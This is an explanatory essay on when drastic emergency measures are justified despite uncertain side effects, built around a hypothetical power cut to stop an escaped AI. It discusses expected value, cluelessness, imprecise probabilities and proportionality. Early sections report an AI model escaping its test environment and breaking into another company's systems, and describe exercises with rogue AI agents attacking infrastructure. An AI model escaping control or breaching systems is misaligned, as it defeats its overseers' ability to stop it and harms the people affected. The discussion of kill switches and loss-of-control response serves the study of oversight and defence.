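# Justifying drastic emergency measures when their side effects are uncertain

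## What counts as a drastic emergency measure

An emergency measure is a harmful or costly action that someone takes quickly to prevent a greater harm they believe is near. Examples include quarantines, forced evacuations, rushed vaccination campaigns and the sudden closure of power stations. Philosophers, lawyers and risk analysts have asked when such measures are justified, a question that is hardest to answer when nobody can predict the side effects.

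In a hypothetical case, officials receive reports that an AI system may have escaped its operator's control and may be copying itself onto other machines. They have perhaps an hour to act. The only remedy quick enough is to cut the power to a group of data centres that also run the patient records of several hospitals and a region's payment system. Hospital patients may die, possibly for nothing, if the officials cut the power, but the AI may spread too far to stop if they wait.

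Parts of this scenario have now happened. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got out of its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recounts the episode and warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. Officials have also rehearsed something close to the full dilemma. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which analysts and current and former officials played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI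 agents launched the attack and have spread worldwide. The sessions record what the players needed to know and could not find out, though four scripted two-hour sessions cannot show what a real government would do.

### The terms of the choice

In the example, the power cut is the emergency measure, and its aim is to stop the AI system. The hospital outage is a side effect, meaning a harm that the measure causes but that isn't part of its aim, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The officials foresee the outage and would cut the power anyway. They may not foresee that the cut will also shut down a pharmacy chain's ordering system, which runs in the same building. Both harms are side effects, but whether the officials foresaw them affects what they have to answer for afterwards.

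Specialists call the danger loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A model that escapes a test environment does not meet that definition if its operator stops it the same afternoon at little cost. A kill switch is any prepared means of rapidly stopping or limiting an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points to precedents in industry, where safety systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. The power cut in the example is less targeted than a refinery's switch because it halts everything that shares the building.

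The officials may fear a catastrophe, meaning a loss so large that ordinary recovery is doubtful. The word covers very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps prosperously, without meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. A civilisation-scale disaster from which people eventually recover is none of these. Each outcome needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system could bring down a banking network does not establish that it could kill everyone, because an argument for extinction must also explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and why no scattered populations would survive.

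The most severe class of response in Gruetzemacher's scheme includes shutting down power and production, and it allows catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. He notes that a loss of power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. At that scale the side effect is mass death, and the action counts as an emergency measure only if the people who order it believe that something worse is near.

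Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can undo a measure, and what doing so requires. A measure can be easy to undo even if its side effects are permanent. An operator may restore electricity within minutes, for example, but a patient may already have died during the outage. Restoring power can also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher argues that if officials relax containment before they have removed the threat, they face the original problem again. An outage planned for an hour might therefore have to last for days.

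### When a situation is an emergency

In *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, the legal philosopher Tanguay-Renaud (2009) defines an emergency as a situation with a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or reduce it. Each element is necessary. A grave but slow harm leaves time for hearings and legislation. A trivial harm can be urgent without excusing very much. A large, fast harm that nobody can prevent or lessen is a disaster but gives no reason for an emergency measure.

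Official definitions of an emergency use different criteria. Among the national definitions collected by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, Australia's is based on the need for a coordinated response, and Barbados's on a serious, unexpected event that demands immediate action. The Hastings Center's *Disaster Planning and Public Health*, a briefing from an American bioethics institute, defines a public health emergency as an extreme event that overwhelms a community's ordinary health services. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, as the Scottish Government summarises it, covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, such as disruption to money supplies, communications and health services. By that standard, the remedy in the opening example could itself cause an emergency.

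Declaring an emergency does not create one. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben has held that circumstances are necessary and objective only when someone declares them so. Tanguay-Renaud replies that this view is wrong and invites abuse, because serious harm and urgency often exist or fail to exist whatever a government announces. For example, proclaiming that an AI system has escaped does not make it true if the system never left its operator's servers.

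He still thinks a declaration matters, though. A government that declares a state of emergency brings a different legal order into force, in which it may do things that are normally illegal. The declaration also notifies the people affected and the bodies that have to hold the government in check. In *Cyprus v Turkey* the European Commission of Human Rights held that a state could not rely on the emergency clause of the European Convention on Human Rights without some formal and public act. A government can therefore go wrong either by declaring an emergency that does not exist or by suspending ordinary law in a real one without declaring it. The label also has effects outside the law, so it matters who applies it. As the University of Edinburgh (2021) points out in an animation on the nature of emergencies, whether the international community feels it must act on a disease outbreak depends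 heavily on whether someone has labelled it an emergency.

*Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2013) treats the foreseeability of some emergencies as a further difficulty for those who must respond. The power cut may be the only quick remedy because nobody built a narrower one beforehand. The players in the RAND exercise wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but thought that the United States had neither done the necessary thinking nor built the means. In such a case the lack of alternatives is real, but the people who use it to justify a drastic measure may be partly responsible for it.

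### Whether the danger is real, whether the measure would work, and what else it would do

The officials in the example are unsure of several things at once, and it is easy to run them together.

Decision-makers do not know whether the danger is real. An alert may come from a faulty sensor, a human intruder or an AI system that is misbehaving but still under control. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run of the RAND exercise argued over who had launched the attack, and that the preferred response depended on the answer. An attack by China would have called for military preparations against China, while one by a rogue AI agent would have called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players judged that they could not do both.

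Whether the measure would work is a separate question. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as relatively straightforward technically, provided that the AI systems are confined to data centres. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly. They add that someone would first have to locate the system, and that in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the first assumes that the system is confined and considers only the engineering, while most of the obstacles in the second concern law, location and institutions.

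The size of the measure's side effects is also uncertain. The RAND players expected their emergency actions to have significant secondary effects on society and the economy, but when they asked how large those effects would be, they got no answer. In the opening example, some harm to the hospitals is close to certain, but it is unclear how much.

A measure prevents harm only if the danger is real and the measure works, but its side effects occur either way. Suppose the officials put the chance of an escape at 50%, and the chance that a power cut would stop an escaped system at 40%. The power cut then has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of stopping an escaped system. New evidence can also raise one estimate while lowering the other, as when signs that the system has already copied itself to servers abroad make an escape more likely but the power cut less likely to work.

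The RAND players looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would take whoever was behind the attack, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These responses can still have harmful side effects, since a hospital may rely on one of the isolated data centres.

The calculation above also needs figures, and some probabilities can be estimated from past records. A hospital that tests its generators every month can count how often they fail to start, and its engineers can use that count to estimate the chance that intensive care loses power. There are no past cases to count for an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They do write the problem as a formula, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), where G(t) is the gap at time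 t between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. But they warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand for a relationship and can't be used to calculate a probability.

People who have to decide often still state a number as a degree of belief, but that number is a judgement, and two careful people may give very different ones. Both the danger and the remedy may involve some events that have a record and others that don't. For example, there are records of generator failures, but there may be none of the effect of losing a region's payment system and its hospital records on the same night.

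### Acting on a false alarm and failing to act in time

A false alarm occurs when the trigger for a measure is met but the danger is absent. Officials can act on a false alarm, or they can fail to act in time against a real danger.

| | Officials cut the power | Officials leave it on |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has escaped** | The cut may or may not stop it; hospitals and payments fail in either case | Failure to act in time: the system goes on spreading |
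| **The system has not escaped** | False alarm: hospitals and payments fail for nothing | No harm |

Engineers divide the errors more finely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a hazard analysis method that looks for ways a controller's action or inaction can make a system unsafe. In one of its cases, an AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. The human controller can fail to take an inadequate agent out of operation, or can do so too late. The controller can also introduce errors elsewhere by modifying an agent that needed no change. Another error is to stop an action too soon or continue it too long. In the power-cut example, this would mean restoring the electricity too early or leaving the wards without their records after the danger had passed.

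With evidence of a given quality, a lower threshold for cutting the power catches more escapes but also shuts down more hospitals unnecessarily. Better evidence reduces both missed escapes and needless shutdowns, but it takes time to gather. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, a post on a personal blog (Goryachev, 2026), reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify whether an alert is legitimate. Half an hour of checking will screen out some false alarms, but it also gives an escaped system another half hour. Doubt can also favour acting sooner. The RAND players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive preventive action, even if that action was disruptive.

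The power cut needs a justification because it harms people who did nothing to cause the danger. The Hastings Center asks for one whenever a public health plan includes coercive measures, though it refuses to rule such measures out categorically. Leaving the power on is also a choice. An official who asks for another day of analysis accepts whatever the system does during that day, and Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, observes that people who neglect the urgency of their situation sometimes invite criticism for it. However, many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who accepts this will want stronger reasons for the power cut than for waiting, but will still want some reason for waiting if hundreds of people may die in the meantime.

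The public health ethicist Nancy Kass, whose list of questions the Hastings Center reproduces, asks what any programme's goals are, how well it achieves them and what burdens it brings. She also asks whether an alternative would lighten those burdens, whether officials carry out the programme fairly, and how to balance its benefits and burdens fairly. Her questions suit programmes that planners can study beforehand. Several more specific questions arise when officials must choose a measure within an hour and cannot predict its side effects.

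An expected-value comparison estimates how probable the catastrophe must be before the remedy is expected to do less harm than it prevents. Proportionality requires that a measure's harm not be excessive relative to the harm it averts, and necessity requires that no less harmful option would achieve enough of the same protection. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or demand action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it, and a remedy with grave side effects may itself be such a threat. Predicting those side effects is a scientific task that people have sometimes had to finish before a deadline. Conditions for starting and stopping specify what evidence triggers the measure and what evidence ends it. Another question is who may give the order, and whether one person, company or state may give it alone. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a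 License to Kill AI?*, finds it still unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

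## Weighing the danger against the remedy by expected value

An expected-value comparison multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results for each option and favours the option with the smaller total. For an emergency measure it comes down to one inequality. Officials should act if

p·e·L > C + q·M

The left side is the harm the measure prevents on average, and the right side is the harm it causes on average. The example below uses invented figures and counts only deaths. It assumes a catastrophe that kills many people but does not cause collapse or extinction.

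| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of the catastrophe if nobody acts | 1% |
| e | Share of that chance that the measure removes | 0.5 |
| L | Loss if the catastrophe happens | 1,000,000 deaths |
| C | Harm that the measure is certain to cause | 500 deaths |
| q | Chance that the measure causes a disaster of its own | Uncertain |
| M | Size of that disaster | 1,000,000 deaths |

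The measure averts 1% × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths and is certain to cause 500, which leaves a margin of 4,500. If q is the probability that it also causes a disaster that kills a million people, the expected deaths from that disaster equal the margin when q is 0.45%. The officials should therefore act only if q is below 0.45%.

A remedy can therefore be less dangerous than the threat and still not be worth using. At q = 0.6%, the measure is less likely to kill a million people than inaction is. On average, acting still kills 1,500 more people than it saves, because the measure removes only half of the danger and kills 500 people for certain.

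The inequality also gives 500 deaths caused by the measure the same weight as 500 deaths caused by the danger. Anyone who thinks there are limits on harming some people to save others has to add those limits separately.

### How a range for q can support either verdict

Suppose the engineers can say only that q lies between 0.01% and 1%. The break-even value falls inside that range, so the verdict depends on the average value of q, which depends on how likely the engineers think each value in the range is.

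They might spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that q is as likely to fall between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. The mean is then (1% − 0.01%) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.215%. The disaster that the measure might cause adds about 2,150 expected deaths, and acting still results in about 2,350 fewer expected deaths than not acting. Or they might give an even chance to each end of the range. The mean is then 0.505%, the disaster adds 5,050 expected deaths, and acting results in 550 more expected deaths than not acting. An even spread on an ordinary scale has the same mean and gives the same result.

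The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the engineers' evidence doesn't distinguish, may not settle the matter, because probability spread evenly over one scale can be uneven over another. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, notes that continuous quantities often have several natural scales, and that in such cases it may not even be intuitively clear which one to use when applying the principle.

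Knowing how the disaster would happen can sometimes settle which scale to use. If it requires several independent safeguards to fail, and the engineers don't know how many are working, each extra safeguard divides q by some factor, so a logarithmic scale makes sense. If it depends only on whether a hospital's backup supply runs through the same substation as the data centre, q is probably near one end of the range or the other. The result also depends heavily on the top of the range. If the engineers raise it from 1% to 3%, the logarithmic mean rises to about 0.52% and acting comes out worse on that scale as well. Estimates of q can also be wrong from the start, as the history of nuclear testing shows.

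### The value of waiting for a test

Officials who think both ends of the range are equally likely should not act now, since acting would lose 550 lives on average. But suppose a short test would reveal which end is true. If q turns out to be 0.01%, they act and save 4,400 lives on average (5,000 − 500 − 100). If q turns out to be 1%, acting would lose a net 5,500 lives, so they don't act, and the net effect is zero. Since the two results are equally likely, waiting for the test saves 2,200 lives on average. If there is a 20% chance that the measure will be useless by the time the test ends, waiting saves 80% of that, or 1,760.

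This gain is an option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the irreversible development of a natural area whose future benefits are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can postpone the road and still build it later, but cannot bring back the forests once they are destroyed. The OECD uses the narrower term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

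Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Officials in the worked example could make the same mistake if they spread q evenly on the logarithmic scale, find that acting now saves an expected 2,350 lives, and decide without looking further. If a test could reveal the exact value of q without risking delay, they would act only when q was below 0.45%, and the expected saving would rise to about 2,760 lives. The test is therefore worth about 410 lives, even though there was already a good case for acting without it.

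Delay quickly erodes that advantage, mainly for people who already have good grounds to act. Once the chance of being too late exceeds about 15%, these officials do better to act at once. The officials who gave each end of the range an even chance should still wait for the test at 15%, and even at 50%, because they would not act without it and so lose nothing by running it.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value can never exceed the value of the information in the overall decision. A pause in which nobody learns anything therefore has no option value.

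Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But in some emergencies officials can learn how the hospitals cope only by cutting the power to one of them, so they learn little by waiting. Also, only one option in the forest example is irreversible, while in an emergency the danger may be irreversible too. If officials can undo the measure within an hour and nobody can undo the catastrophe, acting early may keep more choices open than waiting.

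### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough stake, however improbable, can outweigh any certain cost. The inequality is fanatical because L has no ceiling. Suppose that L is 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone now alive, and that the measure has no chance of causing a disaster of its own. Killing 500 people to halve the danger then passes the test whenever p is above one in 8 million. If L also includes ten thousand trillion future people who would otherwise have lived, the threshold falls to one in 10 trillion. With thresholds this low, an official could justify almost any measure by describing an unlikely catastrophe that it might prevent.

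The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a blog post, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. The same entry separates it from the paradoxes of infinity because all its numbers are finite. In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an astronomical number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep the promise. But he maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility, so the mugger can always name a reward large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic estimates of how slightly an everyday action could affect it. This version is closer to an emergency measure because its enormous stakes aren't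 simply invented by the person asking.

One reply is that the more the mugger promises, the less we should believe him. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, cites a passage where Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way. Pascal gives perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would return with ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance that he would return with 20,000 livres. To block the argument completely, though, p has to fall at least as fast as L rises. That is reasonable for a stranger's promises, because a liar can promise a large sum as easily as a small one, but less reasonable for a physical hazard such as a pathogen, which doesn't become half as likely to spread because twice as many people live within its reach.

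Another reply is to count the remedy's unlikely harms as well as the danger's. If drastic action has a probability q of causing a loss as large as L, then C hardly matters and the test becomes roughly p·e > q, which doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Large stakes then no longer automatically justify acting, but the decision requires comparing two tiny probabilities that perhaps nobody can estimate.

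Officials could also ignore any probability below some cut-off, but small risks add up. A regulator who disregards a one-in-a-million annual risk at each of 10,000 independent plants accepts nearly a 1% chance of disaster each year. The EA Forum's article compares the case for working on improbable but enormous risks with the case for voting, which few people regard as a mugging even though one vote rarely decides an election.

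In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This advice is useful to officials. If they estimate p at one in 10 trillion, the chance of an error in their argument is far larger than p itself, and the estimate is too unreliable to justify 500 deaths. A p of 1% based on observed failures is less vulnerable to this problem. Fanaticism is a serious problem for measures that depend on probabilities too small for any evidence to distinguish from zero, but much less of one for the worked example.

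### Long-run effects that nobody can foresee

L, C and M cover only the deaths that officials can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that foreseeable effects are a tiny part of what an action does. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many important actions affect which people will exist, and that the consequences then branch out on a massive scale that nobody can trace. A power cut, for example, delays thousands of people. Some of them conceive different children than they otherwise would have, and those children and their descendants have effects of their own. If the foreseeable deaths are such a small part of the consequences, it is hard to see why they should settle the decision.

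Greaves accepts much of this as a claim about what will actually happen. She rejects the hope that an action's effects die away over time. She also rejects the hope that they cancel out, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to grow as their number grows. But officials have to choose by expected value, and she thinks the problem disappears there. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the two add nothing to the difference in expected value. This reasoning needs some form of the principle of indifference. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but she thinks it clearly holds here.

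Cases of what she calls complex cluelessness are harder, because people have some reasons to expect that one option will have much better unforeseen effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other, and no agreed way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that prevents child deaths from malaria and so affects the size of the population, which might be good or bad overall. Emergency measures often raise the same problem. A data-centre shutdown that turns out to be a false alarm might teach the public to ignore the next warning, or it might push hospitals to install backups that save more lives than were lost in the shutdown. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

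Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that indirect effects like these leave many rankings of charitable priorities without support. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the line between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves believes. But an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary expected-value verdicts. Greaves observes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or taking a job have the same structure, and that most people make them without paralysis. Paralysis over every such choice seems to her more like a pathology. She leaves open whether charitable donors make a similar mistake by giving too much weight to the same arbitrariness, or whether their unease has a source that her account of complex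 cluelessness misses.

Another forum post, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as a reason for research, because a question is worth studying if a week's study would change your opinion on it. This is good advice for a charity, but officials with an hour to act can follow it only by doing the research before the emergency begins.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose leaving out the people for whom nobody can tell which option is better, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In their stylised example, a donor chooses between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The wish charity has an expected value of 6. The nets' expected value ranges from −60 to 15, because nobody knows how far a larger population would deplete resources. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are clearly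 better. The main objection is that such rules can produce circular rankings. Kollin and colleagues respond by extending their rules to sequences of choices.

In an emergency, bracketing can have the odd result of excluding from the decision the people the measure was meant to protect. Suppose that in the worked example the same million people are exposed to both the danger and the measure's possible disaster, while the 500 certain victims live elsewhere. With q anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, nobody can say whether the measure is better or worse for the million. Officials who bracket the million out consider only the 500, so they don't act.

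The right response to cluelessness, whatever it is, doesn't favour inaction, because leaving the power on also changes who meets whom and which children they have, and its long-run effects are just as hard to foresee.

### Deciding without exact odds

So far the officials have turned a range for q into a single average. Many philosophers and statisticians think such an average is often made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why anyone should be 75% confident in a climate forecast rather than 74.97%. It describes an alternative in which a person's beliefs consist of a set of probabilities that fit the evidence, like a committee whose members each hold a precise view. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess* likewise argues for indeterminate beliefs when the information doesn't warrant a definite estimate.

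The difficulty is that the committee may disagree about what to do. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for this situation. His example is a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, with six bets on offer:

- Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails.
- Bet 2 pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads.
- Bet 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.
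- Bet 4 pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails.
- Bet 5 pays 2.35 either way.
- Bet 6 pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails.

Someone who assigns heads one exact probability will choose bet 2 if that probability is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and bet 1 if it is higher. The table gives Troffaes's results for the coin and the results of applying the same rules to the emergency measure.

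| Rule | Options it permits | Coin bets | Measure, with q from 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The option with the best worst-case expected result | 5 | Do not act |
| Γ-maximax | The option with the best best-case expected result | 2 | Act |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | 1, 2, 3 | Either |
| Maximality | Any option that no single rival beats under every probability | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Either |
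| Interval dominance | Any option whose best expected result at least equals every rival's worst | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Either |

Troffaes doesn't endorse one rule, but he gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. A person who picks bet 2 with a 20% chance and bet 3 with an 80% chance expects 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, which is more than bet 5 pays, yet maximality still permits bet 5. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, and here both permit officials to act or wait. Greaves considers a stricter rule that forbids an option if any probability in the set favours another option, which would make both acting and waiting wrong.

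Γ-maximin gives a definite answer and sounds cautious, but its answer depends on which figures are vague. With p fixed at 1%, the worst expected toll is 15,500 deaths if the officials act and 10,000 if they don't, so under the rule they should hold back. If p is vague as well, anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the worst expected toll becomes 35,500 if they act and 50,000 if they don't, so under the same rule they should act. Precautionary rules, which are meant to work without probabilities, have a related problem.

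The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise beliefs lead to bad sequences of decisions. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. If the bets are considered one at a time, permissive decision rules allow the person to refuse each, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An agency that rules on emergency measures one by one could make the same mistake with two measures whose risks offset each other. Elga later acknowledged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that at least one decision rule for imprecise beliefs forbids refusing both bets. Others reply that even if every such rule failed, the problem would be with how to choose, and the beliefs could still be a fair response to the evidence.

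A commenter on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* offers a more practical defence of exact numbers, and would first try stating one probability together with how sensitive it is to changes in the assumptions behind it. In the worked example, officials may need even less, since they only have to know whether q is above or below 0.45%. Engineers who would never endorse a figure of 0.215% may be willing to answer that question.

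If the engineers can't answer it, the short test still helps. Assume that the test costs nothing and reveals q, but that there is a 20% chance that acting after it will be too late. Testing first then saves more lives on average than never acting if q is below 0.45%, and the two options are equal if q is above 0.45%. Troffaes begins by discarding any option if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. This rules out never acting without estimating how likely each value of q is. The officials must still choose between testing first and acting at once. At q = 0.01%, acting at once saves 4,400 lives on average and testing first saves 3,520. At q = 1%, acting at once loses 5,500 lives on average and testing first loses none.

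## Proportionality, necessity and last resort when outcomes are uncertain

In the worked example, officials adopt a measure that is certain to kill 500 people and averts an expected 5,000 deaths. If the measure killed 4,900 people instead, an expected-value comparison would still favour it. Many moral philosophers would object, because those 4,900 people pose no threat to anyone and have not agreed to die for the rest. Jeff McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* starts from a moral presumption against any act that would harm someone.

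### Harm to attackers and harm to bystanders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common justifications for overriding that presumption. The first is that the person harmed is liable to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it in the circumstances. A man who is trying to murder his rival is liable to be killed if nothing else will stop him. The second is that the harm is the lesser evil. If someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a workman on a side-track to save five other people, the workman keeps his right not to be killed, and the only justification for diverting the trolley is that his death is a lesser evil than theirs.

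McMahan bases two limits on this distinction. Narrow proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to a liable person, and wide proportionality limits the harm to everyone else. Under the narrow limit, a victim may do her attacker more harm than he threatens to do to her, though she may not kill someone who is only about to slap her. The wide limit is much stricter. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan says that the harm to a bystander must be substantially less than the harm prevented, so a victim may not save her own life by an act that also kills one bystander. According to *Proportionality in War*, killing even a fully culpable aggressor seems permissible only if the side effects are not bad enough to outweigh the life saved.

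There is no agreed figure for "substantially". Most people accept one death to save five in the trolley case, so saving ten lives for each one lost would probably be enough in the worked example. Killing 4,900 people to save 5,000 would not be enough.

Emergency measures mostly harm people who aren't liable. A company that recklessly released a dangerous AI system may be liable to lose its revenue during a shutdown, but hospital patients who depend on the same power supply aren't liable to any harm. Quarantine is harder to classify. Someone who doesn't know he is infectious resembles a standard example in this literature, in which the wind blows a man down a well and he will crush the person at the bottom. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, the falling man is liable because he will otherwise kill someone he has no right to kill. Other philosophers reject this because he isn't responsible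 for the threat. If they are right, officials who quarantine an unwitting carrier have to meet the strict test for harming bystanders.

How the harm is spread also matters. Suppose the 500 certain deaths fall at random among the million people the catastrophe threatens. Leaving aside any disaster the measure itself might cause, each person's risk of death falls from 1% to 0.55%, so officials can defend the measure to each of them on the grounds that it lowers their own risk. Officials couldn't offer this defence if the 500 deaths were instead among intensive-care patients in another region, who would die for the benefit of strangers.

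People harmed as the lesser evil keep their rights, so many philosophers think they are owed compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether these people may also resist. Suppose a patient could restore the power to her ward from her bed, but doing so would let the AI system spread. McMahan thinks the workman in the trolley case may save himself by harmlessly jamming the switch, which suggests that the patient may restore the power. Helen Frowe disagrees, arguing that if someone is morally required to divert the trolley, the workman cannot also be permitted to prevent it.

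### Harm that officials intend and harm that they foresee

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, holds that intending a harm is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In its traditional form, it permits an act with a bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent doesn't aim at the bad effect as an end or a means, and the good effect outweighs the bad one.

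In the power-cut example, the officials would be relieved if every patient survived on backup generators, and their plan would still work. Now suppose that they black out the hospital so that the deaths will frighten the company into handing over its access codes. This plan works only if patients die. The death toll may be the same, but these officials use the patients as a means, and supporters of the doctrine would require a far greater good to justify it.

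One objection to distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect is that officials can usually describe their intentions more innocently. They might say that they needed only the appearance of deaths and would have been happy if everyone had secretly recovered. Another is that the patients have the same interest in staying alive whatever the officials intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who accept the distinction can consider it when judging proportionality, so the same number of deaths may be proportionate as a side effect but disproportionate as a means. Some harms of emergency measures are still intended under this distinction. Officials who quarantine travellers intend to confine them, although they don't intend the depression that some will suffer as a result.

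### Necessity and last resort

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2008) explains that just-war theory permits going to war only if the war has a reasonable hope of success, is proportionate and is a last resort, meaning that less destructive means such as diplomacy could not have achieved the same benefits. Necessity is the equivalent of last resort for individual acts within a war.

The last-resort condition makes more sense as a requirement that officials compare the options' prospects, including the chance that trying the milder option will use up the time in which the harsher one would still have worked. If the condition is taken literally, nobody could satisfy it, because a government can always try one more negotiation or spend one more hour checking an alert.

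Lawyers sometimes use these words differently. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* explains that, in the law of self-defence between states, necessity concerns whether measures short of force could stop an armed attack. Proportionality concerns the nature and extent of the response. It doesn't directly limit civilian harm; the law of armed conflict does that.

Lazar (2012) gives the most detailed philosophical treatment of necessity under uncertainty in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. He argues that the simple test of necessity, whether the defender could avert the threat by doing less harm, fails when the options have different chances of success. Suppose a defender can either disarm an attacker, which would break her rib, or shoot her dead, which would work 90% of the time. If any chance of success is enough, the defender must try to disarm her even when that has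 a 10% chance of working, which gives his own life almost no weight. But if the defender may first choose the most effective proportionate option and only then minimise harm, he may kill her even when disarming her would work 85% of the time.

Lazar concludes that no threshold solves the problem. A defender has to compare the options in pairs and decide whether the extra protection one gives justifies the extra harm it risks. The defender also has to weight harm by who suffers it, counting harm to bystanders more heavily than harm to an attacker.

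The same method shows how much extra risk officials might have to accept to spare bystanders. Suppose an escaped AI system will kill 1,000 people unless someone stops it, and officials can either cut the power to a whole site or isolate one building.

| Option | Chance of stopping the system | Expected deaths prevented | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the site | 90% | 900 | 50 |
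| Isolate one building | 85% | 850 | 5 |

Compared with doing nothing, both options are proportionate. Cutting the power to the site prevents 50 more expected deaths than isolating the building but kills 45 more bystanders, so it saves five more lives in expectation. But if killing one bystander is as bad as failing to save two people, the 45 extra deaths count as 90, and cutting the power is unnecessary. At that weight, officials should choose isolation as long as its chance of success is less than 9 percentage points below that of cutting the power. If killing a bystander is as bad as failing to save five people, they should accept a gap of up to 22.5 points.

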